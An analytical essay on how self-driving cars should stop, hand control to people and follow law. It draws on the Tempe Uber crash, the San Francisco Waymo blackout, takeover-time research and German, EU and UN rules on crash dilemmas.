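A stopped car can also harm people it never touches. In August 2023 the San Francisco Fire Department reported that two stationary Cruise taxis had delayed an ambulance carrying a badly injured pedestrian, who later died. Cruise denied this and said the ambulance had room to pass. Such disputes are hard to settle because nobody can observe what would have happened to the patient if the ambulance had arrived a minute earlier.

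The harm could still be large enough to change where a car should stop. Suppose a two-minute delay lowers a cardiac arrest patient's chance of survival by 15 percentage points. If one lane stop in 1,900 delayed such a patient by two minutes, the expected deaths would equal all those in the first row of the motorway table. Stopping on the shoulder is not always better, since ambulances and fire engines often use it to get past traffic jams.

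After further incidents, including the San Francisco blackout, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) demanded in July 2026 that robotaxi companies prevent their cars from obstructing emergency crews. On 31 July it also began consulting on new voluntary guidance, a process that runs until July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists interactions with emergency responders and behaviour after a crash among the possible chapters.

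Texas now requires companies to get state authorisation before they run driverless vehicles commercially. The vehicles must be able to reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails, and the companies must give the authorities a plan for how emergency crews should deal with the vehicles. In California, a law that took effect on 1 July 2026 lets emergency officials send a company an electronic message marking out an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. The cars must also have a device that lets emergency crews talk to a remote operator.

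California's two-minute rule works well for cars that can still drive themselves. It keeps them away from a fire before they can get in the way, and it gives emergency crews priority without requiring the car to compare anyone's risk. It does much less about a car that has stopped because it cannot drive itself, since that car cannot act on the message. Crews need a way to move it themselves. Even at the 6 km/h that the European rules allow, someone on the scene who knows how to operate the car can move it 25 metres in 15 seconds.

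The draft UN guidance covers both situations. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, an automated driving system needs strategies for detecting and following instructions from police and other road-safety agents, such as orders to pull over, give way or move out of the way. These may come through lights, sirens, recorded messages or written signs. If the system cannot respond by itself, the manufacturer may rely on remote intervention or let the agent drive the vehicle.

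An instruction to move can conflict with a reason to stay still. A firefighter may wave a car out of the way without knowing that its steering has failed, and a police officer may do so without having seen a person trapped beneath it. The guidance lists "stop after collision" and "move out of way" as example instructions, but the summary gives no order of priority for when both seem to apply. The person on the scene will usually have more information than the car, except about a fault inside it, so the car needs some way to report such faults to them.

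### Unsafe stops that nobody has to report

Regulators can improve these rules only if they learn where cars stop and what happens next. The UN rules require manufacturers to report certain events, including a car's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed to. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal of 26 April to revise the guidance on this point, points out that the rules require no report when a car reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place. The regulation doesn't define an unsafe place, and it doesn't require a report under this heading when a conflict with other traffic occurs during the manoeuvre.

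A taxi that stopped in the fast lane with its parking brake on would therefore count as a success, while one still rolling slowly towards a lay-by when its battery died might count as a failure. Sandhu and colleagues also list collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operating conditions among the events that manufacturers must report, so the figures would include a lorry running into the stationary taxi, but probably not a fire engine having to take another street.

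SAE was describing the text accurately, and there is a case for leaving it as it is, because two companies might apply the word "unsafe" so differently that their reports could not be compared. But regulators could collect facts instead. The European rules already require a car to record its position and the time whenever it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre and whenever it reaches the minimal risk condition. A company could use these records to report how many of its cars stopped in a live lane and for how long, without judging whether any stop was unsafe.

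The Cruise crash shows why the whole sequence matters. Quinn Emanuel found that the company's first statements to the press described the Nissan's impact and the Cruise car's braking but left out the pull-over, which a report limited to the collision would also have omitted.

### Better engineering or an ethical choice

Many engineers would read this record as a list of faults to fix. The Cruise car misclassified a collision, and the Wuhan taxis failed together. A second forward sensor would let the taxi on the motorway drive to the exit with hardly any added risk. That would be better for everyone in the table except, perhaps, the passengers who paid for the sensor. Maps of lay-bys, reliable detection of people under the car and control centres that keep working in a power cut would have similar benefits. None of these fixes requires anyone to decide whose safety matters more, and together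 they would probably prevent more deaths than any improvement in how cars choose where to stop.

The other reading is that choosing where and when to stop is already an ethical tradeoff. This is true of the motorway case as long as the sensor can fail, because each stopping place is best for somebody. It is also true of the threshold for moving after a collision and the trigger that defines which faults are serious. Better engineering makes these choices rarer and lowers their stakes, but it doesn't remove them, because a backup can also fail, and a company that adds one has to decide how far the car may drive on it.

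The engineering reading fits the worst events better, since nobody defends dragging a pedestrian or leaving passengers in a fast lane when an empty shoulder is nearby. The second reading fits the stops that go as planned, which attract little attention because they look like successes. They include stops on a shoulder where a recovery worker then has to stand beside the traffic.

A car does not need to weigh lives to handle such stops. Its designers could give it a fixed ranking of places to stop (a parking space off the road, then the shoulder, then the lane) and a maximum distance it may drive with each kind of fault. In the motorway example, a limit of 5 kilometres would send the taxi to the shoulder and a limit of 10 would send it to the exit. The person who sets that limit decides how much risk to move from rescuers to the people ahead.

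The case for calculation is stronger here than in a crash. The car may have a minute or more instead of a fraction of a second, and the calculation requires only the traffic density, the distance to the next exit and the expected wait, not anyone's identity or how badly they would be hurt. A company could reasonably let its cars use these figures to choose between the shoulder and the exit. It would still have to decide how much weight to give the recovery worker's risk, and present European and UN rules do not require it to tell the worker what it decided.

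## Handing the decision to a person

A car that cannot continue by itself may be able to request help from a person. In a takeover, someone in the driver's seat starts driving when the car requests it. In remote assistance, someone elsewhere answers the car's queries or proposes a path, but the car still does the steering and braking. Takeovers tend to fail because the driver was doing something else a moment earlier. A remote assistant is already at work, but may be busy with other cars.

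### From the request to the steering wheel

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) gives precise rules for takeovers. It covers systems that drive a car on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic (in practice, motorways). The first version limited these systems to 60 km/h. In June 2022, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted an amendment, WP.29's *UN R157* (2022), that raised the limit to 130 km/h.

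The system must keep checking that somebody is available to drive. It must detect at least two signs, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. Under these limits, a driver who falls asleep at 130 km/h could travel nearly 2 kilometres before the car begins to stop. The system is still driving during this time, so the delay matters mainly if something else goes wrong.

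Before a planned event, such as leaving the motorway, the system must ask the driver to take over early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody responds. For roadworks, missing lane markings or bad weather, it asks as soon as it detects the problem. It keeps driving while it waits, but it must intensify the warning within four seconds, and it switches off any films or games on the car's own screens. Before it gives up control, it checks that the driver is holding the wheel and paying attention. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request unless there is a severe failure.

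If the car cannot avoid a collision by braking at less than 5 m/s², the regulation requires the system to brake harder or steer away, and allows it to keep control until the danger has passed. A compliant car therefore has to handle the crashes in trolley cases without its driver.

### How quickly drivers respond

The best evidence on takeover times comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. In a typical experiment, the car drove itself while a person sat in a driving simulator, often with something to read or watch. Then an alarm sounded or a hazard appeared, such as a stationary vehicle in the lane, and the researchers measured the time until the person braked, steered or pressed a button.

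The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so its participants had no reason to hurry. In urgent situations, where a collision was usually at most eight seconds away, the average was 2.25 seconds. Takeover times therefore depend partly on how quickly people think they need to act.

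Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average. In the few experiments that tested it, closed eyes added 1.19 seconds compared with staying alert. People were one second faster at their second takeover than at their first. They responded 1.41 seconds faster to an audible or vibrating alert than to a purely visual one, although this also rests on few experiments.

These averages are too optimistic a guide to how much warning a driver needs. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual drivers could have taken much longer, and that the analysis measured how soon people acted, not how well. If takeover times average 2.72 seconds with a standard deviation of 1 second, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has the long upper tail typical of human reaction times, one driver in 100 would need more than 5.8 seconds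 and one in 1,000 more than 7.7. Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car.

Zhang and colleagues summarise two reviews of how well people drove after taking over. Less than seven seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver, according to one, while ten seconds seemed adequate according to the other. The UN's ten-second minimum fits these findings, at least for a driver who is awake.

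### Why a dilemma cannot wait

A car on a motorway covers a long distance during a takeover:

| Time | Distance at 100 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 s (average in urgent situations) | 63 m | 81 m |
| 2.72 s (average overall) | 76 m | 98 m |
| 5.8 s (slowest driver in 100, in the example above) | 161 m | 209 m |
| 10 s (minimum wait before the car begins to stop) | 278 m | 361 m |

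If a person or a fallen load appears 60 metres ahead of a car travelling at 130 km/h, the car covers that distance in 1.7 seconds. An average driver would not yet have touched the controls, let alone compared the people on each side.

Even when there is more room, asking the driver can cause a crash that the system would have avoided. Suppose the obstacle is 150 metres ahead on a dry road. A system that takes half a second to react and then brakes fully stops after about 101 metres. If it instead asks the driver and keeps the same speed for the 2.25 seconds the driver takes to respond, only 69 metres are left for braking, and the car hits the obstacle at about 54 km/h.

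At a planned exit, by contrast, the driver has time to put down a phone, look around and take over. If the system signals the driver 2 kilometres before the exit, the car takes 55 seconds to get there at 130 km/h. If the driver does not respond for ten seconds and the car then brakes at 4 m/s², it stops about 524 metres after the signal, well before the exit.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what happened from the car's data.

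| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 72 km/h | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | The software plans to steer around an unknown object partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | The software detects an emergency and begins a one-second delay |
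| 0.2 | 65 km/h | The delay ends, and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | The operator begins to steer |

Whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

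Uber had added the one-second delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. During the delay, the software was meant to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was to take over, but the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision, not just reduce the impact. By then the car could no longer stop in time, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. That left the operator 0.2 seconds to react, less than a tenth of the average takeover time in urgent situations.

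When the delay began, Herzberg was about 22 metres away. If the car had started braking then at 7 m/s², Uber's own limit, and the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to engage, it would have hit her at about 39 km/h instead of 63. On Rosén and Sander's curve, that would have cut an average adult's risk of death from 22% to 3%. The delay was therefore an ethical tradeoff. It spared people in and behind the car some needless hard braking, but relied on the operator to protect anyone in front.

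The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. Over the whole trip, she looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

About 19 minutes earlier, the system had alerted the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could evidently take over when alerted, but Uber also relied on her to notice emergencies without an alert while the car drove a familiar loop.

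Uber had made inattention more likely. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019). It recorded its operators on camera but rarely checked the footage. It also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the test system was driving, because the two could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. This is probably a best case, because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Still, a simple braking rule would almost certainly have done better than waiting for the operator.

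### Lost practice and misplaced blame

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem decades earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate the routine work and leave operators the rare situations that could not be automated. These require the most skill, but the operators are out of practice because the machine does the rest. Bainbridge also pointed out that people cannot keep watching closely for long when almost nothing happens.

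As automation improves, people get less practice at taking over. Someone who travels 15,000 kilometres a year in a car that issues a takeover request every 1,000 kilometres gets 15 chances to practise each year. If the maker improves the system so that it needs help only once every 100,000 kilometres, that person gets one chance in almost seven years, and the situation will probably be unusually difficult.

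The Tempe crash is strong evidence for Bainbridge's point about attention but weak evidence for her point about skill, because the operator reacted too late for driving ability to matter. Participants in the experiments took over faster the second time, which shows that practice helps. But they had practised very recently, so the experiments do not show how much skill a driver loses over several years.

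The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human takes the blame for such a failure, even if that person had little control. The blame that person absorbs protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

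Elish's idea fits part of the case. The operator could do very little in the last 1.2 seconds, because Uber had designed the car to delay braking without alerting her. But she had chosen to watch a show when her job was to watch the road. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, while the full report also criticises Uber's safety culture and Arizona's lack of oversight. It was reasonable to hold her responsible for not watching, but her inattention is not a full explanation, since Uber could have expected it and had removed the second operator.

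A driver in an ordinary level 3 car would have a better excuse, because the maker tells drivers that they don't need to watch the road. If the system signals for a takeover two seconds before a crash, the driver becomes responsible for the car and can be blamed for the crash, despite having almost no time to prevent it.

### Asking somebody outside the car

When a driverless taxi's software can't determine what to do, it sends a question to a remote assistant, who can see the scene through the car's cameras. The question may have to wait in a queue. The assistant then answers or suggests a path, and the car acts on the response if its own checks allow it. Fortune quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying that such cars generally stop while they wait.

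DSHR's Blog (2026) prefers Waymo's use of remote assistants to Tesla's driver-assistance system, which relies on ordinary, untrained drivers when it cannot handle a situation. It calls Waymo's method frustrating for other road users but safe. Remote assistants also have no personal stake in protecting the car's occupants. But they have to divide their time between cars, and the blog estimates that Tesla would need almost 2,000 of them to support its customers in the same way.

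In March 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants for a national fleet of roughly 3,000 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The Voice of San Francisco reports that they worked in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Seventy assistants can be enough on an ordinary day. Suppose each request takes one assistant a minute, and an average of 50 requests arrive each minute, independently of each other. More than 70 would then arrive in only about one minute in 340.

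In a blackout, requests are no longer independent, because many cars meet the same problem at once. If 90 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car will wait more than four minutes. These figures are invented, but they show how a company can staff its service sensibly for normal demand and still fail badly in an emergency.

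### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At some, they sent requests to a remote assistant to confirm that their choice was safe. These requests arrived faster than the assistants could answer them, and cars waited in junctions and traffic lanes.

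Videos showed cars stopped with hazard lights flashing, and Torres (2025) reported that cars froze mid-ride across the city. One resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his flat and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, later put the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500, and KQED reports that these stalls lasted two minutes or more. Fortune had reported that Waymo ran only hundreds of cars in the city, so the figure may count some cars more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency crews. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

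The city also had trouble reaching Waymo. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. California's July 2026 law now requires companies to let emergency crews reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

### Three explanations of the failure

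Waymo blamed the sudden surge in requests. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Waymo has since changed the software so that the company can tell the whole fleet about a regional outage. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, says cars that then meet dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo also told the supervisors that it had improved its emergency staffing and its system for prioritising problems, but would not say how many staff it had added.

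Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to be at fault. He called the blackout an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service as soon as they began having trouble. He says in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. He and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. Cummings also says the federal government should make sure companies have backup remote operations.

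In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a level 4 car should keep moving safely or reach a minimal risk condition without help. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, it is arguably only level 3. Smith wrote most of this before Waymo gave its explanation, and suggested several possible causes of the jams. The cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected every suggestion from the assistants. Waymo might also have managed its queue badly, which could have made delays grow faster than the staff shortage alone would.

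Waymo's account supports the idea that the queue was overloaded. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in the order they arrive could then waste time on a car that cannot move until the one in front does.

Koopman's remedy, suspending the service early, would have been the quickest on the day because it would have kept many cars out of the dark junctions. Smith's criticism applies more broadly, because no company can afford enough staff for every possible surge. If each waiting car had pulled over, the same shortage would have delayed passengers but caused much less obstruction. A car cannot always pull over at a junction, but it could request help before entering one instead of stopping in the middle.

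Waymo's remedy removes the person from a decision that Waymo once thought needed one. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the software can usually cope, and they happened without incident, according to a Waymo statement reported by KQED. But the cars presumably asked for confirmation where the software was least certain, so success at other crossings is weak evidence that they can safely do without it. More decisive cars will block fewer fire engines, though they may also misjudge more crossings and endanger the people there.

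### Choices that a person can make well

There are good reasons to want a person to decide. A person can be asked to explain a choice and held responsible for it. People also understand situations that no engineer anticipated, such as a police officer waving traffic through a flooded junction. And some people may accept a decision about who bears a risk only if a person made it.

These reasons assume that the person is able to decide. It is unfair to hold people accountable if they didn't have enough time to act, and they can't apply their understanding of context if they have been looking at a phone. The argument from legitimacy also depends on who the person is. The driver who takes over is one of the people at risk, and in Bonnefon's surveys many people preferred a car that protected its passengers. A remote assistant has no such bias, but works for a company that wants its cars to keep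 moving. Neither has any special authority to decide how much danger a cyclist should face.

A handover therefore needs enough time, the relevant information, an attentive person and enough staff. Some choices meet these conditions much better than others.

| Choice | Time available | Can a person make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to protect when a crash is imminent | A second or two | No |
| Taking over before a planned motorway exit | Up to a minute | Yes, if the driver is awake |
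| Whether one car should cross a dark junction | Perhaps a minute | Yes, if an assistant is free |
| Whether hundreds of cars should cross dark junctions | Perhaps a minute each | Only with many spare staff |
| Whether to move after hitting a pedestrian | Several minutes | Yes, if somebody can see under the car |
| Whether to suspend a fleet in a blackout | Minutes | Yes, if managers are watching the whole fleet |

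The choices that people can make well are mostly about whether a car should keep driving, rather than whom it should hit. These can still be ethical tradeoffs. During a blackout, a manager who suspends a taxi service may strand passengers to keep the streets clear for ambulances. The manager can weigh this tradeoff using information that no single car has.

The taxi with the failed sensor is a borderline case. A remote assistant might know that the next exit is closed or that a recovery crew is nearby, but the taxi cannot safely wait in the middle lane for the answer. Its designers still have to decide whether, until somebody replies, it heads for the shoulder or brakes where it is. The taxi will follow that default if the reply is slow, so they should choose it as carefully as they would if nobody were going to answer.

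## Rules set in advance by law and public bodies

The company that chooses a car's default action also sells the car or its rides, and the default puts people at risk who never dealt with that company. Lawmakers have a better claim to choose. In *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) argue that companies lack the moral legitimacy to settle such questions when ethics gives no clear answer. In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Kirchmair (2023) also wants the law to settle them rather than companies or individuals, and Himmelreich's view of dilemmas as a political problem supports the same conclusion. If society made the tradeoffs in advance, the car would only have to follow the rules, but the rules would have to be specific enough for engineers to apply. Germany was the first country to attempt a comprehensive law.

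### Germany's ethics commission

In 2016 Germany's transport ministry, the BMVI, appointed a 14-member commission under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Its members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (BMVI, 2017), contains 20 rules. Under the fifth, designers should prevent dilemmas, for example by limiting where cars operate or improving their brakes. The seventh and ninth cover crashes that these measures do not prevent.

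Rule 7 requires a car to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person. The commission knew that the rule could have bad results, since hitting a road tanker might cause an oil spill and damaging other property might cut off a city's electricity. It adopted the rule anyway because engineers could implement it and it would reduce harm in most cases.

Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview headlined "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies", the interviewer asks commission member Christoph Lütge what a car should do if it could hit either a child or an older person. The car will hit one of them, so under the rule something other than age must determine which, such as who is in the car's lane. A car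 that always brakes in its lane complies with this part of the rule without detecting anyone's age.

### Reducing the number of victims

The commission could not agree on how the number of people injured should count. Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against one another, but under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

The BMVI report reconciles these statements by distinguishing a policy from a decision in a particular crash. When engineers write the software, nobody knows who the victims will be. If the software reduces everyone's risk equally, it is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later harms. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which protects the whole population although it harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. But it refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person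 to save several, following a 2006 judgment in which the Constitutional Court rejected the sacrifice of innocent people to save others.

The condition that everyone's risk must fall equally is stricter than it sounds. Suppose that in 100 crashes a car must either hit and kill a lone cyclist or hit a wall and kill its three passengers. If cars chose at random, about 50 cyclists and 150 passengers would die. If they minimised deaths, 100 cyclists and no passengers would die. Total deaths would fall by half, but the cyclists' risk would double, so the vaccination argument would not apply to them. The argument works only if people are about equally likely to be on either side of the tradeoff.

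The commission's condition also helps in choosing between the two driving programs that Awad and colleagues compare. Both programs leave 20 people dead. The first cuts passenger deaths by 81% and cyclist deaths by 75%, while the second cuts passenger deaths by 99% and cyclist deaths by 5%. Only the first comes close to meeting the condition, because it reduces deaths in the two groups almost equally.

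The commission also thought the answer might differ if several people were already in imminent danger and all that mattered was saving as many as possible. It reached no consensus on this and recommended further study. Deciding who is already in danger is difficult. If a car with failed brakes is heading for five people and could steer towards one, only the five are in its path, but an engineer could also describe all six as threatened because the car will hit somebody. Describing all six as threatened makes steering seem like saving as many people as possible rather than sacrificing the one.

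### What Germany turned into law

The government used the commission's report as a basis for its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021), and the act took effect in July 2021. The act requires an accident-avoidance system that aims to prevent and reduce harm, gives human life the highest priority, and does not weight people by personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable. It doesn't include the commission's ban on offsetting victims or its cautious approval of reducing their number.

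The government explained that a general framework for programmers was more suitable because no list of individual dilemmas could ever be complete. This is a fair reason not to legislate for every possible crash, but the act also leaves some general questions unanswered. Kriebitz and colleagues point out that it doesn't define "personal characteristic". If a car must hit either a jaywalker or somebody crossing legally, its engineers need to know whether obeying the law counts as one.

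They also want a clear statement about the number of victims, though they think the act probably follows the commission and the Constitutional Court in rejecting the offsetting of lives. Kirchmair thinks the act regulates dilemmas too little to be a model for other countries. He argues that the state's duty to protect life under the European Convention on Human Rights supports minimising harm, perhaps even when this means offsetting lives. An engineer who read both articles would still not know whether to take the number of victims into account.

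The act is more specific about ordinary obstacles. As the Library of Congress (2021) summarises it, a car must enter a minimal risk condition by itself if it could continue only by breaking traffic law. The bill gives the example of an obstacle in one lane of a road with a solid centre line. Human drivers would take turns to pass it, but an automated car may not cross the line on its own. It can suggest a manoeuvre to a technical supervisor, a person outside the car who may oversee several vehicles, and send data to help the supervisor decide. If the supervisor proposes a manoeuvre that would endanger anyone, the car must stop instead of carrying it out.

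This arrangement lets a person make an exception to a traffic rule but not override the car's safety checks. It works well for one blocked lane. If a storm blocked hundreds of lanes, the supervisors could fall behind, as Waymo's assistants did in San Francisco, and the cars would obstruct traffic while obeying the law.

Parliament also changed whose safety the minimal risk condition protects. The government's definition referred to the greatest possible safety for other road users and third parties, but left out the passengers. Parliament replaced this definition in May 2021, according to the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), and the final version, which Kriebitz and his co-authors quote, adds the vehicle's occupants. Under the first wording, a manufacturer could have argued for stopping wherever other people were safest,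 even if stopping there endangered the passengers.

### The European ban and the vulnerable

The European regulation's ban on weighting people matches Germany's, but its rule against prioritizing the car's occupants goes further than the German act. The March 2026 amendment changed neither European rule.

The European Commission also wants the car to take into account how vulnerable road users are when it tries to avoid or soften a collision. This could conflict with the ban, because age is a personal characteristic that also affects vulnerability. An older pedestrian is more likely than a younger one to die from the same impact. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) advises manufacturers and authorities on how to apply the regulation, but offers no guidance on this part. The most natural reading is that a car may give cyclists extra protection because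 they have no metal shell around them, but may not protect an older cyclist more than a younger one. The Munich planner's harm model treats cyclists in roughly this way.

The ban covers only unavoidable risks to life, so a car can still use age for other purposes. If it recognises a child beside the road, it may slow down because children are more likely to run out. Predicting what somebody will do is different from deciding how much their life counts, but allowing such predictions makes the ban harder to enforce. If an inspector staged the same crash with a child-sized dummy and an adult-sized one, and the car took different paths, the reason might be a prediction rather than a forbidden weighting of lives by age. If the car used a written formula, the inspector could look for that weighting directly.

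The European Commission's 2026 amendment is much stricter for self-parking cars, requiring them to avoid every collision with a person or obstacle in their path. Even at the 30 km/h limit, a car needs more than 4 metres to stop, so it can comply only by driving more slowly wherever somebody could step out close in front. Slowing down prevents dilemmas and is practical in a car park, but it would be difficult to require on a main road.

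In 2020, an expert group chaired by Bonnefon advised the European Commission to approach dilemmas through the distribution of risk. The group thought it might be impossible to regulate a car's exact behaviour in an unavoidable crash. It considered that behaviour ethical if it resulted from distributing risk throughout the car's driving in order to improve road safety and reduce inequality between groups of road users. This approach would cover how much room a car gives cyclists on every trip, so it would affect far more people than a ban that applies only when a death may be unavoidable. But the regulation contains no general duty to distribute risk fairly.

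### As safe as a careful driver

Under the broader test in the UN rules of 2026, an automated driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* reports that manufacturers must provide evidence from simulations, test tracks and real roads.

The rules leave room for different ways of applying the test. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they determine the safety level of a "competent and careful human driver", allowing for national differences. GlobalAutoRegs lists two possible approaches, one based on a reference driver and the other on behaviour. The guidance was still a draft when UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) was prepared for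 a September session.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government called for evidence on these principles in June 2025. At that time, it expected the act to be fully in force in the second half of 2027.

A reference driver works well when there is one person to avoid. Suppose the reference driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². At 50 km/h, this driver stops within 28 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 35 metres ahead, an automated car that hits the pedestrian fails the test. If the pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, the reference driver also hits them, at 37 km/h, so the automated car passes the test if it hits them at that speed or less.

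The test gives no such answer when careful drivers would make different choices. Suppose a child runs into the road, and the driver can brake and probably hit the child or steer into a wall and risk serious injury. If 600 of 1,000 careful drivers would brake and 400 would steer into the wall, both actions are compatible with careful driving. The standard sets a minimum level of skill, and equally skilled drivers can disagree about how much danger to accept for a stranger.

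Human drivers also spread the risk because they disagree about what to do, while identical software would not. In 1,000 such emergencies, human drivers would endanger the child 600 times and themselves 400 times. A fleet programmed to brake would endanger the child every time. Each car would do only what a careful driver might do, but the fleet as a whole would endanger children more often than the drivers it replaced.

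The law is also lenient towards human drivers for reasons that don't apply to engineers, who write their instructions months before a crash and cannot claim to have acted in a panic. The BMVI report explains that a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save others acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. A court judges this afterwards, from the circumstances of the case, and the commission doubts that anyone could turn such judgments into general instructions.

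Limits on overall crash figures also do not settle how risk should be divided between passengers and other road users. The European regulation gives a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation as an example. Under that limit, a fleet of 10,000 taxis that each drive 12 hours a day could cause about four deaths a year. Ciuffo and colleagues stress that manufacturers may use other measures if they can justify them, but any measure that only adds up deaths would count four dead passengers the same as four dead cyclists.

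### Following the duties in traffic law

Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford University, and collaborators at Ford propose that self-driving cars follow the duties drivers already have. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes says a car should obey traffic law unless it must break a rule to avoid a collision. In his view, the car also owes a duty of care to every road user, even one who caused the danger by breaking the rules. It should use its full abilities to avoid hitting that person without "dragging anybody else into it".

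Suppose a pedestrian crosses against the signal, 10 metres in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h. What the car should do depends on who else is there:

| Possible escape route | What the car should do |
|---|---|
| The oncoming lane is empty | Cross the centre line if this avoids the collision |
| A car is approaching legally in the oncoming lane | Brake in its own lane |
| Somebody is standing on the pavement | Brake in its own lane |

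The car never compares the number of people or their chances of survival, so the result would be the same if five pedestrians crossed against the signal. It needs information about where the lanes are and who has priority, which it already needs in order to drive. Traffic law also requires the driver behind to leave enough room to stop. Gerdes thinks a company whose car killed one person to save five could face significant liability, because nothing in the existing social contract justifies such a calculation.

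The proposal is less clear about small risks. Suppose the car could miss the pedestrian by moving a metre towards the oncoming car, while staying on its own side of the line, with a one in 10,000 chance of touching that car. Braking in a straight line would leave the pedestrian with a 0.7% risk of death, which is 70 times the chance of touching the other car, and that contact might hurt nobody. Refusing to move would be hard to defend. A duty of care normally requires reasonable caution rather than zero risk, so Gerdes could allow the move. But somebody would have to decide how large a risk to an uninvolved person is reasonable, which is an ethical tradeoff. Lawlor's exception for negligible risks has the same problem.

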